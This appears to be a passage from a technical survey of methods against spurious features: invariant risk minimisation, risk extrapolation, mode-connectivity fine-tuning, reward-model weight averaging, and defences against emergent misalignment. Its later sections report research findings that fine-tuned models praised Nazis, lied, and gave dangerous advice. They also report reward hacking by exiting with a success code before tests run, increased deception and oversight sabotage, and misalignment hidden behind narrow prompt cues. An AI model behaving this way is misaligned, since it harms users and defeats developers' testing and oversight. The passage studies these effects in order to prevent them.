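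where m is the number of training domains. With λ_min = 0 this is group DRO. A negative minimum lets the objective extrapolate. If λ_min = −1 and there are two domains, the worse domain gets a weight of 2 and the better one a weight of −1. The spurious predictor then scores 2 × 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.46, as if the rise from 0.10 to 0.28 had continued for one more step of the same size. The stable predictor still scores 0.30. In this example, any minimum weight below about −0.11 leads to the same choice.

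The other form adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)$$

The spurious predictor's risks add up to 0.38 with a variance of 0.0081, while the stable predictor's add up to 0.60 with no variance. The stable predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss once β exceeds 0.22/0.0081, or about 27.

| Objective | Spurious predictor | Stable predictor | Selected |
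|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (ERM) | 0.19 | 0.30 | spurious |
| Worst-case risk | 0.28 | 0.30 | spurious |
| Minimax extrapolation, λ_min = −1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | stable |
| Variance penalty, β = 30 | 0.62 | 0.60 | stable |

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues found the variance form simpler, more stable and more effective. Under both forms, a model can improve its score by raising its risk in the easiest domain. This may be necessary for the model to give up a spurious feature, even though it seems perverse. The researchers also prove that, in a linear model with squared error, a predictor whose risks are equal across three different interventions on each input must rely only on the causes of the answer. This condition is hard to meet when a system has thousands of inputs.

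### The Coloured MNIST test

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. To create Coloured MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A classifier that relies only on shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label, but reversed the colour with a probability of 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain. In training, colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the domain, so it predicts the label better than shape does. In the test domain, it matches only 10% of the time.

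Krueger, Caballero and colleagues ran risk extrapolation on the same task with the IRM researchers' settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Risk extrapolation, minimax | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Risk extrapolation, variance | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

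IRM and both forms of risk extrapolation lost about 16 points of training accuracy, but their test scores were within seven points of a model trained without colour and within three points of one another. Group DRO still relied on colour. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues note that some of these results came from tuning on the test set, a weakness that became important in later comparisons.

IRM offers no protection against *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues created three variants of Coloured MNIST with this kind of shift, for example by varying how common certain digits were in each domain. Risk extrapolation did better than IRM in all three. In the hardest conditions, the researchers tried 340 combinations of settings, and IRM never beat chance. Risk extrapolation beat chance with 4.4%,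 23.7% and 2.0% of the combinations, depending on the variant, so it usually failed as well.

Risk extrapolation does badly when some domains are inherently noisier than others. It treats a domain's high risk the same way whether the model has learned too little or no model could predict well there, and it can make predictions worse everywhere to equalise the risks. IRM handles this case, because the best classifier can stay the same even when some domains are noisier.

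### Too many spurious features for too few domains

Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature and two training domains. Real data seldom have that many domains per spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with d_e features whose relation to the answer varies between domains, and others whose relation is fixed. It assumes unlimited data from each of E training domains. When the observed inputs are a linear function of the features, IRM recovers the best stable predictor if E is greater than d_e. If E is d_e or less, IRM's best solution relies on the varying features.

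This happens because several spurious features can compensate for one another. Suppose grass is more informative in one country and blue sky in the other. Some blend of the two can be equally informative in both, and so satisfy the IRM condition. The blend also helps predict the training labels, so a predictor that adds it to shape has lower risk than one that uses shape alone. Data from a third country would normally rule out the blend, but each additional spurious feature requires another domain. Text contains very many features that might correlate with human approval, so developers who applied IRM to language data would be unlikely to have enough domains.

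The situation is worse when the relationship between features and inputs is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features close to the training data and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero because the penalty is measured on training examples, and almost all of them lie in the region where the predictor uses only stable features. In a sufficiently different domain, the predictor matches ERM on nearly every input, and its accuracy falls close to zero if the spurious relationships reverse. The same argument applies to penalties on the variance of risks. A model could therefore pass an invariance check on all the available domains and still fail in the situations the check was meant to cover.

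The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap, so the predictor can in effect memorise where they lie. They cite other researchers' argument that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the domains overlap substantially. In Coloured MNIST the overlap is complete, since both colours and all ten digits occur in every domain and only their frequencies differ. Arjovsky and colleagues had called their own linear guarantee pessimistic about the number of domains and conceded that they could not prove a non-linear one.

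Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault in IRMv1 that does not depend on the number of spurious features. In their example, shape matched the answer in 90% of cases in all three domains, while colour matched it in 80% and 75% of cases in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. The exact version of IRM ignored colour and had a loss of 0.18 in every domain. ERM used colour a little and had a test loss of 0.28. The predictor that exactly satisfies the IRMv1 condition used colour more than ERM did and had a test loss of 0.38.

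The gradient penalty failed here because it measures only whether rescaling the whole output would reduce the loss. A predictor can mix colour and shape so that no rescaling helps in either training domain, even though the meaning of colour differs between them. Kamath and colleagues prove that this problem can persist even with infinitely many training domains. In this example, however, the extra loss did not reduce accuracy, because all the predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers and differed only in their confidence. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) similarly concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and can overfit to spurious features.

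### The comparison with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who developed IRM, later tested it against ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a standard benchmark of nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. Every algorithm had the same network sizes and the same amount of tuning. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

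When the researchers chose settings with held-back examples from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. A method that matches feature statistics across domains had the highest average, 67.2%. Under this and two other ways of choosing settings, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also outperformed the best previously published results on four common datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that larger networks, careful tuning and strong *data augmentation* (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images) explain much of ERM's performance, and add that the same techniques might also improve other methods.

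The results on Coloured MNIST are the most damaging to IRM. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy in the training domains, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over all three domains as the hidden one. When they chose settings using examples from the hidden domain, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM therefore had a large advantage only when it was tuned for the test domain. Accuracy in the training domains is a poor basis for choosing λ because models that use colour score higher there, so a λ large enough to remove colour is likely to be rejected. Holding out one training domain at a time did not solve this either. Both methods fell below chance, with ERM at 34.2% and IRM at 36.3%.

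Some of the other results are weaker evidence about invariance than the averages suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the remaining six datasets, the domain changes what the pictures look like but probably not which label a given picture should have. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well on such tasks, where people label images by looking at them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

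Risk extrapolation did no better on DomainBed. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues ran the variance form on four of the datasets and found it comparable with ERM; it scored 52.1% on Coloured MNIST. It did better in reinforcement learning, where they added spurious features to simulated robots' observations. They tuned the methods on one task and tested them on two others, a walking figure and a finger spinning an object, and risk extrapolation outperformed both IRM and ERM. Tuning on a related task is fairer than tuning on the test domain, but it requires a task with similar spurious features.

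A later analysis of Coloured MNIST supports the view that IRM reduces the danger without removing it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) trained predictors on domains where colour and label agreed 90% and 80% of the time, then calculated their worst-case risk in a domain with a different link between colour and label. That risk was about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM, which is roughly a third lower than for ERM.

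### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

A reward model can also learn spurious features. It usually learns from pairs of replies by maximising

$$\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

where R is the reward and, as in DPO, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies to the prompt x. If raters often choose longer replies because these tend to be more complete, the model can learn to reward length itself. Reinforcement learning then makes the system's replies longer without making them better. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists other attributes that can play the same role, including flattery and references to demographic groups, and adds a causal regularisation term to reward-model training to counter them.

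IRM would need preference data from labelled domains in which the value of length or flattery varied, and such labels are rare. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that infers the domains from additional information about each example while learning the stable features. Zheng and colleagues did something similar during RLHF, using a classifier to divide replies into the two groups that most violated invariance. In most recent work on reward models, researchers instead name the attributes that should not matter and train the model to disregard them.

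One way to favour stable features is to edit the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) first identifies attributes that make an answer better, which might include accuracy for a factual question. A language model then rewrites replies to improve or worsen one of these attributes at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The reward model also learns to rate two replies as equally good when they differ only in spurious attributes. Some of these neutral pairs keep the relevant content fixed, while others are matched with an unrelated question, so the qualities that mattered for the original question no longer count.

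The approach depends on edits that change only the intended feature, but such edits are difficult to make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a work on biases in preference models, uses one prompt to have a language model rewrite a reply as a vague overview that touches on many topics without explaining any. It uses another to get a precise version of roughly the same length as the vague one. Without the length instruction, the precise version might also be longer or shorter, and a comparison of scores would mix the effects of vagueness and length.

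Other methods build the invariance into the model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) represents each shortcut as a family of transformations, such as ways of lengthening a reply, and treats all the resulting versions as equivalent. It then uses an approximate measure of distance between sets of equivalent replies to correct the reward for several shortcuts at once. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the model's internal representation of a reply into a causal part and a non-causal part. On mathematics problems, the model's average reward for preferred answers hardly changed with their length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. The paper also reports less sensitivity to flattery than strong baselines. The length test used problems from the same distribution as the training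 data, so it doesn't show whether the model would also ignore length on unfamiliar problems.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested multimodal reward models, which judge replies to prompts that include images, under distribution shift. These models often learned shortcuts based on text alone, which the researchers could detect by removing the images. The shortcuts gave high accuracy on data like the training set but generalised poorly to other data. The researchers' training algorithm raised average accuracy across six out-of-distribution scenarios from 68.1% to 78.5%. No method improved on ERM's average across the DomainBed datasets by more than one point, and the gain here may be larger because the researchers knew which shortcut to remove. The figures measure the reward model's accuracy, not the behaviour of a system trained on its scores.

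*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a broader kind of failure that need not involve a named attribute. A reward model is unstable on a pair of replies if some change that preserves their meaning reverses its preference. One proposed remedy uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find and suppress the unstable ones. Another trains a small additional component to correct the reward. The definition suits rewordings but is harder to apply to flattery, because users are sometimes right, and a reward model that gave no credit for agreement would also mark down correct answers that agreed with them. To learn to distinguish flattery from correct agreement, a reward model needs comparisons in which the user's stated opinion changes while the facts stay fixed, which requires someone who knows the facts.

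## Using the shape of the loss landscape to change what a model relies on

Group DRO and the invariance penalties compare a model's losses on different groups or domains. Another set of methods compares the weights of different models and the loss at points between them. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in the loss landscape, and large networks have many points where the loss is low. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress, two networks with equally low loss can compute their answers in different ways. For example, one might recognize a cow by its shape and the other by the grass around it. The loss at points between two such networks gives some evidence about whether they rely on the same features, and developers can use it to push a model away from a feature they don't want it to use.

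### Paths between trained models

Suppose two networks have the same layout and weights θ₁ and θ₂, both with a low loss. A path γ between them gives a complete set of weights γ(t) for each position t, from γ(0) = θ₁ to γ(1) = θ₂. The simplest path is a straight line, which averages each weight in one network with the corresponding weight in the other:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2$$

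Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call the two networks *mode connected* along a path if, for every t between 0 and 1,

$$L(\gamma(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_1) + t\,L(\theta_2)$$

where L is the loss on a chosen dataset. The left side is the loss of one network, the one at position t. The right side is a weighted average of the losses of the two original networks. Networks that meet this condition on the straight line are *linearly* mode connected. The *loss barrier*, as *BUMP* (2026) defines it for two networks with similar losses, measures how far they are from meeting it:

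$$\max_{t\in[0,1]} L(\gamma(t)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big]$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst point on the line has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4.

A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with input x, two weights a and b, and output abx gives the output x with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives zero for every input. In larger networks, the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units together with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) calls such symmetries a major practical obstacle to linear connectivity, and researchers often reorder one network's units to match the other's before measuring a barrier. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have further symmetries,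 and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) finds that accounting for these can reduce or eliminate the barrier. Networks that share the early part of their training often need no reordering, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). Fine-tuned copies of a single model are therefore the easiest to compare.

### What a barrier indicates

Lubana and colleagues test what a network relies on by randomizing one attribute of its inputs, such as the background of a photograph, and checking whether the loss rises. If it does not, the network is *invariant* to that attribute. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same attributes. The researchers conjecture that two networks with no low-loss straight line between them, even after allowing for symmetries, must be mechanistically dissimilar.

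The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a spurious feature to some or all of the training pictures: a 3 × 3 pixel box whose location depended on the class. The box is easier to learn than the object, and networks trained with it came to rely on it. The researchers found no low-loss straight line between these networks and networks trained without boxes, even after reordering the units. They did find low-loss curves, by training a third set of weights to bend the path. A sufficiently large network always has some continuous low-loss path between two solutions, so only the absence of a straight path is evidence about which features the networks use.

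The fine-tuning experiments matter more in practice. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on pictures with boxes and fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium *learning rate* (the size of each gradient step is set by this), the networks stayed linearly connected to their old weights and still relied on the box when it reappeared. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks ignored the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if the box had indicated the class in every original training picture. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so they had to learn new features to do the task.

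A developer who fine-tunes gently on clean examples can therefore get good results on those examples while the model still relies on the spurious feature. The clean pictures contain no boxes, so a network that uses the boxes when they appear has the same loss on these pictures as one that never uses them.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found similar evidence in language models trained on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of these models tend to predict that it does whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The five models that relied most on this shortcut were well connected to one another but poorly connected to the five that relied on it least.

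The theoretical support is narrower. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Lubana and colleagues prove that two models relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected, however one reorders their units, so switching to a simpler or more complex feature means crossing a barrier. A training method would need the converse, that crossing a barrier changes the features, and only the experiments support that. A low-loss line between two models also does not prove that they use the same features. In linear regression, any average of two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two rely on different inputs.

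### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues turned the conjecture into a training method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT). It starts from a network with weights θ_C, trained on a dataset D_C that contains a spurious attribute C. It also needs a small labelled dataset without that attribute, D_NC. The new weights θ minimise the sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(D_{NC};\theta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\lambda_B - L_{\text{CE}}(D_C;\gamma(t))\big| \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar r_k(D_C) - \bar r_k(D_{NC})\big\|^2$$

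Here γ(t) = (1 − t)θ + tθ_C is a point on the straight line between the new weights and the old ones, K is the number of classes, and r̄_k is the network's average internal representation of class k, taken from the layer before the output. L_CE is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. Each term has its own job:

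1. The cross-entropy term trains the network to classify the clean examples correctly.
2. The barrier term moves it away from its old solution. The algorithm draws a random t, usually not far from one half, computes the loss at γ(t) on the original data, and changes θ to bring that loss closer to a target λ_B. Lubana and colleagues set the target to 1.
3. The invariance term pulls together the average representations of each class with and without the spurious attribute. Because it compares averages, it does not require the same picture in both versions.

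At the start, θ equals θ_C, so every point on the line is the old network. Its loss on the original data is close to zero, and the barrier term is close to 1. The term shrinks as θ moves to where the points in between have higher loss on that data. The term uses a target loss of 1 because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and without a target the algorithm could keep raising the barrier forever. A loss of 1 is moderate. It corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right class, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

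The barrier term does not specify which features should change. Lubana and colleagues showed this on Dominoes, a dataset that joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of a clothing item that indicates its class. When they trained a network without the invariance term on data in which 90% of the pictures had the clothing cue, it correctly classified 66% of photographs without the cue but only 21.2% of those with the correct cue. The network had learned to answer against the cue, which also creates a barrier but still depends on the cue.

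The barrier term as written also doesn't account for symmetries. A network could in principle satisfy it by rearranging its units without changing its behaviour, so developers have to test the resulting network on inputs where they have changed the spurious attribute.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained on 47,500 pictures and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean ones. The spurious cue occurred in 60% to 90% of the original training pictures. Besides CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, Lubana and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, the colour and location of a box together indicated the class.

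They tested each network on pictures with no cue, with the correct cue and with a random cue. They also kept the cue but replaced the picture with a random one. High accuracy on this last test means the network follows the cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks whose original training data had the cue in 60% of pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning used a medium learning rate.

| Dataset | Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random picture |
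|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| Dominoes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.4 | 96.8 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| Dominoes | CBFT | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 |

On CIFAR-10, CBFT removed almost all reliance on the box and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than two points. On Dominoes, the drop was more than five points. Two other methods that fine-tune on clean data did much worse with random cues on CIFAR-10. Retraining only the last layer reached 36.3% accuracy, and retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network reached 21.0%. A network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean pictures did not rely on the box but was right only 47.5% of the time, so CBFT kept much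 of the skill from the original training.

On CIFAR-100, CBFT only weakened the network's reliance on the cue. When 90% of the original pictures had the cue, accuracy with a random cue was 23.2%, and the network followed the cue in 46.0% of the random pictures. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 9.8% and 57.9%.

The barrier term seems to matter more on the harder task, based on tests that removed one term at a time. With the cue in 60% of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy with a random cue was 69.3% without the barrier term and 68.8% without the invariance term, so either term alone produced most of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier term cut accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%, while removing the invariance term made no real difference.

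These cues were artificial and easy to separate from the rest of the picture, and the researchers knew exactly what to remove. The results are good evidence that the method can remove a known shortcut from a small classifier, but they provide little evidence about how it handles features that are entangled with the right answer.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Other methods depend on models staying connected. One of them addresses a common side effect of fine-tuning, which is that a model improves on data like its new training set but gets worse on other data. The method WiSE-FT, introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), averages the weights before and after fine-tuning:

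$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The original model here is *zero-shot*, meaning it can do the task without training on labelled examples of it. In one experiment with an image model, α = 0.8 gave 2.2 points more accuracy under distribution shift than the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, stayed within 0.2 points. *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* (2023) describes gains both on the training distribution and outside it.

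The average is useful only if the loss stays low between the two models. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that an α near 0.5 usually works well, but reports that it did not for models trained with the paper's own method. Those models' weights may have left the low-loss region that ordinary fine-tuned models share with the original model.

More recent evidence is also mixed. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tried to preserve a vision-language model's visual reasoning by averaging its weights with those of a reward model fine-tuned from it. No mixture predicted preferences better than the fine-tuned model. The mixtures also scored lower on visual understanding than the weighted average of the two models' scores, so the models were not linearly connected on that skill.

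Averaging weights with WiSE-FT helps when the original model has something worth keeping. CBFT suits the opposite situation, where the spurious feature came from the original model and moving back towards that model is likely to restore reliance on the feature.

### Averaging several reward models

Weight averaging has a more direct use in alignment, against the reward over-optimisation that can occur during RLHF. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models and average their weights in three steps:

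1. Start each reward model from the same pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune each on the same preference data, but with a different order of examples and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate.
3. Average the M sets of weights into one reward model, and use that to train the policy.

The models must differ enough to make different errors, but stay close enough to remain linearly connected. Shared pretraining usually keeps them close. Ramé and colleagues tried averaging several checkpoints from a single training run, which takes less compute, but accuracy was lower.

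To see why averaging helps, consider first the average of the models' scores. Suppose each model's error on a reply has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If six models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to 58% of a single model's variance, σ². Adding more models reduces it further, but never below ρσ², because errors that all the models share do not cancel. When the models' weights are close together, the scores change almost linearly with the weights, so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the scores. Averaging the weights also leaves one model to run instead of M.

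Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging also suppresses rarely learned features more strongly than score averaging does. In a simplified two-layer network, the first layer detects features and the second sets how much each one counts. If a fraction p of the training runs learn a feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights multiplies both the detector and its second-layer weight by p, so the strength becomes p². A feature that one run in five learns therefore has a strength of 0.04 instead of 0.2, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full strength. The calculation assumes that there are very many runs and that features do not overlap.

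The same calculation shows the limit of the method. If raters tend to prefer long replies, every run will probably learn to reward length, and averaging will preserve it. The researchers compare features that are stable across runs to those IRM looks for, but their runs all use the same data, so agreement between them is no evidence that a feature would stay reliable in another domain.

The researchers tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts, using small reward models from Google's PaLM family and preference labels from a larger PaLM model. To test it under distribution shift, they collected 92,000 comparisons between summaries written by other models. The gains in accuracy were small. In the plotted comparisons, single models, averaged weights and averaged scores all had accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, averaging the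 weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging the scores. It was also more accurate under shift, by less than a percentage point.

The difference was much larger when the reward models were used to train a policy. A separate, larger reward model scored the quality of the policy's replies. With a single reward model in training, this score rose at first and then collapsed. Averaging six models gave a higher peak and a later collapse, and averaging ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak. A policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Small gains in accuracy can have such a large effect because reinforcement learning favours the replies that the reward model overrates. However, the PaLM model that supplied the training labels also judged these comparisons, so the test could not reveal any bias that came from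 the labels.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) instead averages policies that were each fine-tuned on a different reward. This lets developers choose a balance between the rewards after training. The averaged policies sometimes did better than policies trained on a weighted sum of the rewards.

### Language models and the need for clean data

WARM shows that weight averaging can help align language models, but Lubana and colleagues tested CBFT only on small image classifiers. No one appears to have published a test of whether CBFT preserves honesty or any other alignment property in a large language model. Recent work on larger models has concentrated on finding connections between them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), for example, measures barriers between independently trained language models by their loss on text, which does not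 show whether two models would behave equally well towards users.

The main practical obstacle is that developers must know the spurious feature and have labelled data without it. This may be feasible for flattery, where the original data could be questions in which users state an opinion that usually matches the right answer, and the clean data could be questions in which they state no opinion. It is much harder when nobody has identified the feature. In CoinRun, developers would have had no reason to collect levels with the coin elsewhere unless they had noticed that it always lay by the end wall, and if they had noticed, they could simply have added a few such levels to the training set. CBFT would therefore be most useful when developers discover a shortcut late, have few clean examples and would find it too expensive to repeat the original training.

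## Stopping harmful training data from changing behaviour elsewhere

CBFT deals with a shortcut in how a network does one task. Training a language model on one task can also change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in its training data. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

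### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not warn users about them. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. They sampled many answers to each question, and another language model judged which were misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled a coding task.

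Two comparison datasets help to explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not cause it either when users requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The insecure code alone therefore cannot have been responsible. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model infers bad intentions only when the flaws have no innocent explanation.

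Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They argue that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that wrong advice is more likely to come from a malicious one. On this account, becoming more like that character lowers the model's training loss but also makes it behave badly in other conversations.

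"Write insecure code" and "act maliciously" fit the training data about equally well, much as "move right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites evidence that the broad solution, acting maliciously, is more stable and needs a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, which would explain why training tends to find it.

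The size of the effect varies a lot. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 25.3% after training on bad legal advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.67% and 35.00% across its models and subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) also caused emergent misalignment with harmless examples of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A filter that removed only dangerous content would miss these examples.

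### Reward hacking in realistic coding tasks

Few developers would deliberately train a model on 6,000 insecure programs. Reward hacking is a more likely source of bad examples because it can arise during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a typical hack, in which the model's program exits with a success code before any test checks its work. If the environment rewards this, training makes it more common.

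MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned such hacks in a realistic reinforcement-learning pipeline at Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues report that the models also became misaligned in other situations. RLHF on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. Anthropic has since reported that adding tool definitions to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, reduced misalignment in agentic tasks.

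Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active, a sign of change that was not visible in the answers to the general questions. Both results indicate that reward hacking can affect other behaviour, but they differ on how far the effect spreads.

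### Mixing harmful data with good data

The simplest remedy is to dilute the harmful examples. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of harmful ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, so a mostly clean dataset may not be safe even below these thresholds.

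Dubiński and colleagues tested whether dilution removes the misalignment or only makes it harder to find. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Of these, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual general questions, and it matched the original model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. When the researchers changed the questions to involve the sea, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to a user who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

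This is called *conditional misalignment* because it appears only when a prompt contains cues that resemble the harmful training data. A narrow cue causes misaligned behaviour across a broad range of subjects, including ones the recipes didn't cover, such as how to answer a bored traveller.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked each model the general questions twice, once without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) and once with one that asked for the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

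| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned without the coding prompt. With it, cutting the share from 90% to 20% made little difference. The training objective helps to explain why. If ρ is the share of harmful examples, training minimises

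$$\rho\,L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) + (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{good}}(\theta)$$

When the prompt reveals whether an example is harmful or good, a model can make both terms small by behaving badly in one context and well in the other. This solution is the same for any ρ, as long as both kinds of data are present. Good examples therefore counteract harmful ones mainly in contexts that resemble the good examples.

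The choice of good examples also matters. Kaczér and colleagues look for those that a misaligned model would find hardest to predict:

1. Deliberately train several misaligned models on harmful data from other subjects.
2. For each candidate example d in a general collection of good replies, compute the average loss of the misaligned models, L_mis(d), and the loss of the aligned model, L_al(d).
3. Give each example the score below, where ε is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating.
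4. Drop refusals, which otherwise make the trained model less coherent, and mix the highest-scoring examples into the fine-tuning data.

$$s_d = \frac{L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

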